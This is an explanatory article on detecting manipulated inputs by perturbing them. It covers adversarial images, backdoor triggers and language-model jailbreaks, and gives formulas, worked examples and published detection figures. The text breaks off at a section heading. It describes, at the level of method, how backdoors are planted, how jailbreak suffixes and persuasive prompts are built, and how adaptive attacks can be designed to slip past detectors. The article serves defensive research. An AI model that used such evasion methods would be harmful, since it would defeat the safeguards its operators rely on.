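# Detecting manipulated inputs by how a model's output changes under small perturbations

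## What the test measures and which inputs it is meant to catch

Perturbation-based detection is meant to catch inputs that someone has tampered with to make a machine-learning model misbehave. The detector makes slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is unusual, the detector flags the input. The method leaves the model unchanged and checks inputs one at a time while the model is in use. Researchers have applied it to image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

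### Three kinds of manipulated input

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after an unnoticeable change. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces it. Goodfellow and his colleagues used the network's gradients to find which direction to change each pixel to increase the network's error. They then changed every pixel by the same amount, 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

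The attacker in this case controls only the pixels of the input, and attacks an ordinary model that is already in use. Access to the model's gradients makes the attack easier but is not essential. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, describes methods that succeed using only the model's answers to queries, typically fewer than a thousand.

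A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually during training, and the trigger is the input pattern that activates it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, planted a simple backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images and relabelled them as "7". The trained network classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for an untampered network. When the square was present, it classified 99.86% of digits as "7".

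Here the attacker controls all or part of the training. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, distinguish full control, where a customer has outsourced all the training to the attacker, from partial control, where the attacker can interfere with only part of the process. In both cases, someone must later present the model with an input containing the trigger. This is easy because one trigger works on every input and can be a physical object. Gao and colleagues give the example of black-rimmed glasses that make a face-recognition system identify any wearer as a person with privileged access.

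A jailbreak is a prompt written or optimised to make a language model answer a request it would normally refuse. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that declines to explain how to build a bomb, but complies when the same request is followed by a short run of word fragments and stray punctuation. A search algorithm chose those characters, which are called an adversarial suffix. The attacker controls only the prompt.

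Vassilev and colleagues list other kinds of jailbreak, including prompts that people write by hand, such as role-play scenarios, and requests put into a rare language or an encoding such as base64. Robey and colleagues built their method on the fragility of optimised suffixes, and a fluent role-play prompt may not be as fragile.

### The four steps

Detectors for all three attacks follow roughly the same procedure.

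1. Make K altered copies of the input with a perturbation operator, which is a rule such as adding noise, blurring, blending in another image or swapping characters.
2. Run the model on each copy, and usually on the original as well.
3. Summarise the change in the output as one number, the sensitivity score.
4. Compare the score with a threshold, and flag the input if it falls on the suspicious side.

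In its basic form the score is an average distance:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(f(x),\, f(T_k x)\big)$$

Here x is the input, f(x) is the model's output for it, T_k x is the k-th altered copy, and d is the distance between two outputs. For an image classifier, f(x) is a list of probabilities, one per category. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses the L1 distance for d, which adds up the absolute differences between two such lists. It ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of one category before the alteration and another after it.

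Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.05 for "panda", 0.90 for "gibbon" and 0.05 for everything else. For three altered copies, it gives (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). Their L1 distances from the original output are 1.30, 1.20 and 0.10, so the score is the average, 2.60 / 3, or about 0.87. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the picture, though one of the three copies barely changed the output.

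Other choices of d suit other outputs. If d is 1 when the top category changes and 0 otherwise, the score is the share of copies on which the label flips. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) computes this "flip score" from mirrored, blurred, brightened and compressed copies of the picture. For a language model, two harmless answers to the same question can differ in every sentence. A jailbreak detector can therefore pass each reply to a judge, a function that returns 1 for an objectionable reply and 0 otherwise, and compare the judge's outputs instead of the wording.

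Published detectors also use scores other than the plain average. Xu and colleagues keep only the largest distance among a handful of alterations, because they assume that different alterations expose different attacks. An average would dilute a strong reaction to just one alteration. They acknowledge that the maximum also picks out whichever alteration does the most damage to an unmanipulated picture, which can raise the number of false alarms. Gao and colleagues leave f(x) out of the score and measure how uncertain the model is about the altered copies. They use entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one category. Like the plain average, both scores measure how the model responds to altered copies and are then compared with a threshold.

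### Too much change, or too little

The suspicious side of the threshold depends on the attack. A detector flags adversarial images and optimised jailbreak suffixes when the output changes too much, and trigger-carrying inputs when it changes too little.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) shows that when a small mask slides across an image, the model's confidence drops more and its label changes more often if the image is adversarial than if it is clean. Adversarial suffixes are also brittle. Robey and colleagues found that altering 10% of a suffix's characters could bring the attack's success rate below 1%.

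The backdoored digit reader does the opposite. Gao and colleagues blended an ordinary 8 in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predicted digit varied between blends. When they stamped the square on the same 8 and repeated the blends, the model predicted 7 every time.

The two kinds of detector use perturbations of different strengths. A detector of adversarial images uses perturbations mild enough that an ordinary image keeps its label, so it flags an input when the output changes too much, that is, when the change score s(x) is above a threshold τ. A detector of triggers uses perturbations strong enough to disturb an ordinary image's label, so it flags an input when the output changes too little, with s(x) < τ.

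One detector with one setting therefore cannot catch both adversarial images and images carrying a trigger. An image with a trigger would pass a filter for adversarial images because the model's output barely changes when the image is perturbed. Flagging small output changes instead of large ones would not help much if the perturbations stayed mild, because the outputs for ordinary images would change just as little. Detecting both kinds of input requires two perturbation operators and two thresholds.

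### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose a tester runs 200 manipulated and 1,000 ordinary inputs through a detector and gets these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
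| Manipulated inputs | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Ordinary inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 170 / 200, or 85%, and the false-alarm rate is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. Moving the threshold to catch some of the 30 missed inputs will usually add to the 50 false alarms, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Names for these quantities vary between papers. Gao and colleagues call the false-alarm rate the false rejection rate, and they call the share of manipulated inputs that the detector misses the false acceptance rate, which is 15% in the table. Papers also compute detection rates over different sets of inputs, so two papers can report different rates for detectors that behave identically. Xu and colleagues, for example, normally include only adversarial images that fooled the classifier. They count failed attempts separately because they consider an alarm about a failed attack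 a useful early warning, not a mistake.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two adversarial images score 1.4 and 0.6 and three ordinary images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the adversarial image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For a trigger detector, a low score is the suspicious one, so the tester has to reverse the order before calculating AUROC. Otherwise, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 will appear to have one of 0.02.

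Boughdiri and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.1% for a trained classifier that combines the flip score with other instability measures. Because this figure measures the whole system, it doesn't show how well the flip score would perform alone.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output they wanted. For jailbreak suffixes, it is the fraction of request-and-suffix pairs that produce an objectionable reply. For backdoors, Guo and colleagues compute it on inputs that contain the trigger, excluding those that already belong to the attacker's target category. If the target is "7", for example, a network that labels a 7 with the trigger as "7" may be classifying it correctly.

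All of these numbers depend on what the attacker knew. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, to fool the model and pass the detector at once. Its form depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls the pixels can search for an image that the model misclassifies and whose score stays under the threshold. One who controls training can train the model so that clean and trigger-carrying inputs produce similar entropy, an attack that Gao and colleagues consider. One who writes a suffix can search for one that still works after character changes.

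Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and later broken by stronger attacks. They call for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks. A detection rate measured only on attacks not designed to evade the detector is best read as an upper estimate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their main results as applying to "static" adversarial examples.

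### Detecting an input and repairing it

A defender who runs a model on several altered copies of an input can use the outputs in two ways. For detection, the defender measures how much the outputs disagree and flags the input if the disagreement is large. For repair, the defender combines the outputs by averaging or voting and uses the result in place of the original output. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) treats the two as complementary, since identifying a tampered input does not by itself make the model resistant to tampering.

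Detecting a manipulated input is easier than classifying it correctly, because the perturbation only has to change the model's output, not restore the right answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, reducing the colour depth of small photographs to 4 bits raised the classifier's accuracy on images altered by one strong attack from 0% to 84%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 94.84% to 93.11%. They judged results of this kind too weak for a stand-alone defence and instead used the same alterations to build a detector. Flagging an input also allows responses that correcting its label does not. For example, a drone can return to base, and the operator of an online service can identify the client sending the attacks.

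Jailbreak filters often detect attacks and repair the output in one procedure. The filter of Robey and colleagues gets replies to many altered copies of a prompt, takes a majority vote on whether they are objectionable, and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. They describe the vote as detecting adversarial prompts, but the user receives a repaired answer. The operator cannot tell from the vote alone whether an attack took place, because a harmless question and a successfully disarmed jailbreak both end with a majority of acceptable replies. To flag an attack, the operator would also have to run the unaltered prompt and check whether its reply contradicts the vote.

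Voting across altered copies can make a backdoor attack worse. The model classified every altered copy of the stamped 8 as "7", so a vote would unanimously confirm the attacker's answer. The defender has to treat this agreement as a warning and reject the input, or stop trusting the model.

### Where the detectors came from

Work on adversarial examples for neural networks dates from 2013. The image detectors described here date from 2017, when Xu and colleagues compared a classifier's output before and after simple image processing. The first papers on backdoors in deep networks appeared the same year. In 2019 Gao and colleagues reversed the test by blending incoming pictures with others and flagging those for which the model's answer stayed constant. In October 2023 Robey and colleagues extended the approach to language models, making random character changes to jailbreak prompts and taking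 a vote over the responses. New image detectors have also appeared, including the sliding-mask test in 2025 and *AEGIS* in June 2026. The later image detectors tend to combine several measures of instability, while the first used a single distance.

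## Why manipulated inputs react differently to small changes

A tampered input can respond unusually to a perturbation for three reasons, which favour different perturbation operators.

- The input may lie close to a decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the model switches from one label to another. A small push then carries it across.
- The perturbation may erase the manipulation. Blurring can smooth away a pattern of pixel changes, and swapping characters can break an adversarial suffix.
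- A trigger may override everything else in the input. The output then stays the same however much the rest of the input changes.

Closeness and erasure make the output change too much, as it does for adversarial images and optimised suffixes. Override makes it change too little.

### Distance to the boundary

The easiest model to analyse is a linear classifier with two labels. It computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x + b, and picks a label by the sign of the result. The boundary between the labels is a plane, and an input x lies at distance r = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖ from it.

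Suppose a detector adds Gaussian noise, drawing a separate random number with standard deviation σ for each pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can change the label. That part also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The label therefore flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

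where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

When σ = 0.25, an input at r = 0.1 flips with probability Φ(−0.4), or about 0.34, and an input at r = 1 flips with probability Φ(−4), or about 0.00003. A detector that makes ten noisy copies of each input will find at least one flip 98.5% of the time for the nearer input and about 0.03% of the time for the farther one.

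An attack that looks for the smallest successful change leaves the input just past the boundary, where noise can easily flip its label. Suppose an ordinary picture lies 1 unit inside the "panda" region. If the attacker moves it 1.1 units towards "gibbon", it ends up only 0.1 units past the boundary. If the attacker instead moves it 2 units, it ends up 1 unit past the boundary, and noise flips its label as rarely as it flips the original's. An attacker who can make a larger change can therefore avoid this sensitivity to noise.

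Real networks have curved boundaries, but a flat boundary is a fair approximation for many of them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) infers the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. If a linear model misclassifies 1% of an input's noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the boundary must be about 0.23 away, because Φ(−2.3) is about 0.01. For the neural networks in the study, most test images lay close to this linear prediction.

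### Random directions and the worst direction

Gaussian noise is a much larger change than the formula suggests. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 0.25 × √150,528, or 97 units, but it typically moves the image only about 0.25 units towards or away from the boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction can move it just as far with a change of length 0.25.

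A random change to the input moves a linear model's output about √d times less than the worst change of equal length, where d is the number of values in the input. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. If the vector's direction is random, each squared component averages 1/d, so a typical component is about 1/√d. A random change must therefore be about √d times longer than the worst change to move the output equally far.

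Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result, in which the attacker searches for the best change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The length needed to flip the label is then about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction (m = 1), this factor is about √d, or roughly 400 for ImageNet's large photographs. When m is one hundredth of d, the factor is only 10. The estimate is loose for a single direction, which may run almost parallel to the boundary, and it tightens as m grows.

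The theorem applies to curved boundaries only if their curvature is small relative to the distance and the dimension. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and image collection, using 1,000 images for each. The measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted lengths, for subspaces ranging from the full space down to one hundredth of its dimensions.

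Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bounded the probability directly. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the input, then

$$P(\text{flip}) \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

where n is the dimension. For the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection, and noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is about one in ten million.

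They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 categories apart and found that most images were vulnerable to a small adversarial change. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. Random changes up to twice as long as the adversarial one flipped 0.17% of the vulnerable test images at least once, and changes ten times as long flipped about 41%. If the boundaries were flat and at the measured distance, almost no images would have flipped even at ten times the length, so either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack overestimated how far away they were. On ImageNet, which has far more dimensions, random changes ten times as long flipped only 2.5% of vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

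Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to find out whether an ordinary image has an adversarial neighbour. A detector has a different task, because its input may already be adversarial. The weakness of random noise is partly an advantage for this task. Ordinary images tolerate a lot of noise, so a detector can use a σ large enough to change the model's output for an image 0.1 units past the boundary, but too small to change it for an image 1 unit away from the boundary.

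High dimension also makes attacks easier. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average squared pixel change needed to fool a classifier fell about fifteenfold on one image collection as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The trend appeared even though real images violate the assumptions behind some of the theorems that predict it.

### Curvature around adversarial images

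A flat boundary explains instability by distance alone. The shape of the model's output around the input can add to it. For a small change e, the output is approximately

$$f(x+e) \approx f(x) + e^{T} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{T} H e$$

The gradient g is the slope of the output at x. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the output curves along different directions.

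Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the gradients and eigenvalues around original and adversarial images. The eigenvalues were about ten times higher on average around the adversarial images. The class the model chose had the smallest gradient for 99% of the original images, which it classified correctly, but for only 1% of the adversarial images, which it misclassified.

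The gradient comparison used the default setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small adversarial change. This setting requires only a wrong label, not a confident one, which makes detection easier.

The effect of curvature on a noise-based detector depends on how many directions are curved. Under Gaussian noise, the slope term averages to zero, and the curvature term averages to σ²/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues. One very large eigenvalue may therefore greatly affect an attack along that direction but have little effect on a detector that spreads its noise over thousands of directions. A tenfold increase in all the eigenvalues would matter for both.

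*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) measures how much noise can be added to an image before fewer than 70% of the noisy copies keep its label. Natural images usually withstood much more noise than adversarial ones, across several classifiers and attacks, on both handwritten digits and ImageNet. The paper presents this as strong evidence that adversarial images lie inside narrow cones or highly curved regions. But the linear example produces the same pattern without any curvature, so the noise test cannot distinguish a curved boundary from a nearby one. Dziedzic and Krishnan's direct measurements are better evidence for curvature.

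Adversarial images can sit in flat regions as well as curved ones. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes an attack that searches for adversarial images in flat, smooth regions, because such images are more likely to fool other models. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) proves that flatness implies robustness locally but not globally. It also describes flat regions in which a model is confidently wrong. An adversarial image in the middle of such a region would look stable to a detector.

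How a manipulated input reacts to small changes depends on the model as well as the attack. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) shows that the loss surfaces of ordinary networks curve strongly in certain directions, and that training on adversarial examples, called adversarial training, flattens them. Any part of the signal that comes from curvature will probably be weaker on a model trained that way.

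### Erasing the manipulation

A small perturbation can change the output for a manipulated input by removing the feature that caused the wrong answer. If this is why manipulated inputs react differently, a perturbation chosen to remove that feature should detect them better than random noise of the same size. If they react differently because they lie close to a decision boundary, the size of the perturbation should matter but its kind should not.

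Dziedzic and Krishnan tested this on attacks tuned to make the smallest possible change. They compared two kinds of random noise with three kinds of compression, including reduced colour depth. Each attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. All five operations restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on ImageNet, and each worked best when it moved the input by about the same distance. For these attacks, closeness explains the result well enough, and there is little sign that compression removed anything that noise left in place.

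They also added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to a single adversarial image. The prediction moved from the adversarial class to the original class, then to unrelated classes once the noise overwhelmed the image. The range of noise levels that restored the original class, which they call the recovery window, was wide when the attack had barely changed the image. It narrowed as the attack grew, and closed while the attack was still invisible to the eye.

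In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, the most common label among noisy copies of an adversarial image was often not the original image's label. This makes noise unreliable for recovering the original label, but detection only requires the adversarial label to change.

Erasure is easier to see in text. Characters are discrete, so they can't each be changed by a tiny amount as pixels can. Swapping one character in an optimised suffix can change how the model splits the whole string into tokens, the word fragments it processes. The suffix was optimised using the original tokens, so the new ones may have no effect.

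### Triggers that override the rest of the input

The linear formula also describes a simple backdoor. Suppose the trigger adds a large constant to the score of the attacker's class, so that an input carrying it lies deep inside that class's region, perhaps at r = 4 when an ordinary input lies at r = 1. With σ = 0.25, neither input's label flips often enough to notice. With σ = 1, the ordinary input flips 16% of the time and the triggered one 0.003% of the time, so a trigger detector needs stronger perturbations than a detector of adversarial images. The perturbation must also leave the trigger intact, because erasing it will change the label.

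In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that an image classifier's predicted label rarely changes under noise when a backdoor trigger is active. This was not obvious, because a picture of a dog with a small sticker still looks almost entirely like a dog, so one might expect it to lie close to the "dog" region and be unstable. They planted triggers in image classifiers, made 250 noisy copies of each test image, and calculated the entropy of the predicted labels. A pattern that the network had not seen in training did not stabilize the label.

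The effect was stronger in networks that had learned their trigger better. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the trigger's success rate and the average entropy was −0.77. Grosse and colleagues interpret this to mean that the image's other features become irrelevant once the trigger is present.

Their test separated active triggers from ordinary data with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on a collection of clothing images. It compared the spread of entropy in whole batches of images, so these figures don't show that a detector could judge a single input as accurately.

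Unusual stability does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues searched for small patterns that would push every image into one chosen class, and found them even for networks with no backdoor. Their test flagged all of them. The patterns weren't in the training data, but they dominated the network's output in the same way a backdoor trigger does. The test gave no consistent result on another kind of all-purpose adversarial pattern, which doesn't force all images into the same class.

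### How large a change a flip requires

An input's distance to a deep network's decision boundary is hard to measure, but every run produces logits, the class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) used logits to prove a simple condition that any label flip must satisfy.

Let z be the logits for the original input and z′ the logits for an altered copy. The logit displacement is Δ = z′ − z. The logit margin γ is the gap between the highest and second-highest entries of z. If the label flips, then

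$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

where the double bars denote ordinary Euclidean length.

The proof needs only a few lines. Let a be the class with the highest original score. If the label flips, some other class j has caught up with it, so z′ⱼ ≥ z′ₐ. Writing each new score as the old score plus its displacement and rearranging gives

$$\Delta_j - \Delta_a \ge z_a - z_j \ge \gamma$$

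The last step holds because class j started at least γ behind class a. The left-hand side is at most |Δₐ| + |Δⱼ|. For any two numbers p and q, (p + q)² is at most 2(p² + q²), because the difference between them is (p − q)². Therefore

$$\gamma \le |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_j^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

The final step holds because the full length includes these two entries and possibly others. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier or the perturbation.

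Suppose a picture has logits of 5.0 for "gibbon", 3.5 for "panda" and 1.0 for "other", so its margin is 1.5. The label can flip only if the displacement is at least 1.5 / √2, or about 1.06. Three altered copies show how the condition works:

| Displacement | Length × √2 | New logits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, +0.5, +0.1) | 1.11 | (4.4, 4.0, 1.1) | No flip, as the condition guarantees |
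| (−0.9, +0.8, 0) | 1.70 | (4.1, 4.3, 1.0) | Flips to "panda" |
| (+0.9, +0.8, 0) | 1.70 | (5.9, 4.3, 1.0) | No flip, though one was possible |

The last row shows that a large displacement is necessary but not sufficient, since both scores rose together. The constant √2 cannot be smaller, because a displacement of (−0.75, +0.75, 0), which has a length of 1.06, makes the top two scores equal.

### When altered copies add nothing to confidence

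According to the inequality, a flip needs a small margin, a large displacement or some of both. The margin can be computed from the model's output on the original input, so running altered copies can add information only about the displacement.

Kalita and Singh turn this into a condition under which instability is redundant for finding ordinary mistakes on untampered images. Suppose two images have identical logits, but only one is classified correctly. If perturbations tend to displace their logits in the same way, stability doesn't help identify the wrong prediction. More formally, if displacement is independent of correctness given the original logits, no score built from label flips and confidence changes can improve on the best score built from those logits alone.

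They tested the condition with six mild perturbations: a two-degree rotation, slight changes to brightness and contrast, weak noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of perturbed copies that keep the same predicted label with the average change in confidence. They compared this score with the model's confidence on the original input, which is the highest probability in its output.

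Consistency was worse than plain confidence at finding errors. For convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, consistency had an AUROC of 0.819 and confidence 0.876, a difference of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency scored lower in all 16 combinations of network and image collection. The gap was smaller for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, at 0.904 for consistency and 0.920 for confidence. When the model was at least 90% confident, the share of copies that kept their label was barely better than chance at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.508.

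Kalita and Singh also tested whether larger displacements went with wrong predictions among images with similar margins, after sorting the images into ten groups by margin. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance, and it exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of 84 runs. On clean data the operators moved correctly and incorrectly classified images by similar amounts, and the margin largely determined which labels flipped.

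These results suggest that the ordinary images a detector flags by mistake will mostly be ones the model was already uncertain about. They do not show that perturbation fails to detect tampering, because they concern the model's errors on unmanipulated images.

### When an attack has corrupted the confidence

The redundancy condition can fail when an attacker has chosen the input to make the confidence misleading. If a model is roughly linear near an input, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the slope, which is how fast the margin shrinks as the input moves towards the boundary. Suppose two images both have a margin of 8, which for two classes means more than 99.9% confidence. One has a slope of 8, so it lies 1 unit from the boundary. The other is an adversarial image with a slope of 80, so it lies only 0.1 units away.

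The two images have identical confidence scores, but noise with σ = 0.25 flips the first image's label 0.003% of the time and the second's 34% of the time. The second image's steep slope can be detected by running the model on altered copies, but not from its output on the original image alone.

How much perturbation tests add to a plain confidence check depends on the attack. If the attacker stops as soon as the label changes, the margin is small and low confidence may be enough to detect the image. Dziedzic and Krishnan observed this low confidence with the Carlini-Wagner attack on its default setting. Other attacks continue until the wrong class has a high probability. Changing the label again then takes a large perturbation, and confidence is misleading because it is higher for attacked images than for ordinary ones. Kalita and Singh confirmed that consistency under small changes detects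 such an attack better than confidence does, provided the attacker is unaware of the detector.

They found a similar effect without any attacker. The CIFAR-10 networks became badly overconfident on images corrupted by random noise, and a score based on blurring alone then detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring erases part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise. The choice of operator did matter here. Across 19 types of corruption, adding consistency to confidence helped more when the model was more overconfident, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

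When Kalita and Singh fitted the combined score on corruptions other than noise and then tested it on noise, the gain in AUROC shrank to 0.002. Instability scores may therefore be worth adding to confidence only if the detector has been fitted on examples of the kind of tampering it will face.

### Why jailbreaks might be fragile

Language models have no simple measure of distance between prompts, so the argument that jailbreaks are unstable rests on how attackers find them. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods need many rounds of refinement to produce a working jailbreak. They infer that successful prompts are rare and scattered among failed ones. The model's safety training blocks most harmful requests and leaves only small, isolated gaps, so a slight change to a successful prompt should push it out of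 its gap.

An attacker usually starts with a plainly harmful request that the model refuses, then rewords it until the model complies. A small change that undoes part of this rewording should make the model refuse again. Small changes to a harmless prompt should not cause a refusal, because the prompt was not made by rewording a refused request.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring from a long search that the accepted regions are small. A search may also take many rounds because a large region is far from the starting point or because the search method is poor, and prompts in the middle of a large region would survive small changes. The argument also assumes that the model would refuse the underlying request if it recognised it, and that the altered prompt remains clear enough to recognise. If either assumption fails, the model may produce gibberish or continue to comply. Robey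 and colleagues base their guarantee on a narrower assumption, k-instability, under which a suffix stops working once at least k of its characters change.

Lin and colleagues tested their version by adding noise to token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. They tried about 1,200 noise strengths per prompt. The model refused every successful jailbreak at one or more strengths and never refused any of the harmless prompts. This supports their claim that jailbreaks have refusals nearby. It is weaker evidence that jailbreaks are fragile, because a jailbreak would count as refused even if only one of the 1,200 attempts produced a refusal.

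The pattern of refusals also contradicted the simplest version of the theory. Lin and colleagues had expected weak noise to have no effect, moderate noise to cause refusals and strong noise to produce gibberish. Strong noise did often produce gibberish, but at lower strengths refusals and unaffected answers alternated. Refusals therefore don't begin at a fixed distance from a jailbreak. One random change of a chosen size can easily fail to cause a refusal, so the detector has to search for a change that does.

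With a limited number of attempts, that search detected some attacks far more often than others. On each of three models, it detected at least 99% of jailbreaks from GCG, a method that optimises nonsensical suffixes. It detected between 88% and 100% of jailbreaks from another attack, which alters a suffix by random search, but only between 52% and 68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses a language model to discover and combine persuasive strategies. One possible reason is that a strategy spread over a whole passage depends less on any particular token than a suffix does.

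## Detecting adversarial images by comparing altered copies

Detectors of adversarial images differ in how they alter the image and in which part of the model's response they measure. The earliest compare class probabilities before and after simple image processing. Others measure how the logits change when noise is added, or count how many steps a new attack takes to change the label. Attackers who knew how the detector worked later defeated several of these methods, so the detection rates below apply only to attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector.

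### Feature squeezing

A standard colour image can show about 16 million colours, far more than people need to recognise what is in it. Xu and colleagues argue that this extra detail lets an attacker hide a perturbation. Their method, feature squeezing, removes some of the detail and checks whether the classifier's output changes.

1. Reduce the colour depth. To keep i bits per colour channel, multiply each value between 0 and 1 by 2^i − 1, round to the nearest whole number, and divide by 2^i − 1 again. With 5 bits, 0.39 becomes 12/31, or about 0.387.
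2. Separately, smooth the original image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. If a 2×2 window contains 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 1.00, the filter picks 0.22, the larger of the two middle values, and the stray white pixel disappears. For colour photographs, a second filter averages similar-looking patches from a wider area.
3. Run the classifier on the original and on each squeezed copy, and compute the L1 distance between each copy's probabilities and the original's.
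4. Take the largest distance as the score, and flag the image if the score is above a threshold. The threshold comes from ordinary images alone, and no more than 5% of them may exceed it.

Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary picture probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for "panda", "gibbon" and "other". The squeezed copy whose probabilities differ most from these gets (0.86, 0.08, 0.06), so the score is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. An attacked picture gets (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Rounding its colours gives (0.10, 0.85, 0.05), a distance of 0.10. Smoothing it gives (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), a distance of 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5, which is the score because it is the larger of the two distances.

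At the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the detector passes the first picture and flags the second. Half the L1 distance is the probability that has moved between categories, so this threshold corresponds to a shift of 57 percentage points.

Their 2017 results for the best combination of squeezers on each image collection were:

| Images | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
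|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

These figures are mainly of historical interest. They are averages over up to eleven attacks, with 100 starting images for each, and they depend heavily on how many false alarms are allowed. Xu and colleagues' detector caught only 61.88% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 when they lowered its false-alarm rate to 1.28% to compare it with a competitor.

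Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 21% of images from FGSM, the one-step gradient method used in the panda example, and 55% from BIM, which repeats that step several times. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector missed more images from these two older attacks because they make larger changes than the squeezers can undo.

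The operators also miss different attacks. On images of digits, reducing the image to pure black and white detected every image from a Carlini-Wagner attack that changes many pixels moderately. It detected only 56% of images from a version that changes a few pixels drastically, because rounding cannot restore a pixel that has gone from black to white. A 3×3 median filter detected at least 89% of those images. This is the practical reason to combine several operators and keep the largest distance.

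An operator that is too strong makes the threshold useless. When Xu and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 photographs to one bit per colour, so many ordinary images changed label that the 5% threshold rose to 1.9997, just under the maximum of 2, and detection fell to 1.3%.

### The log-odds test

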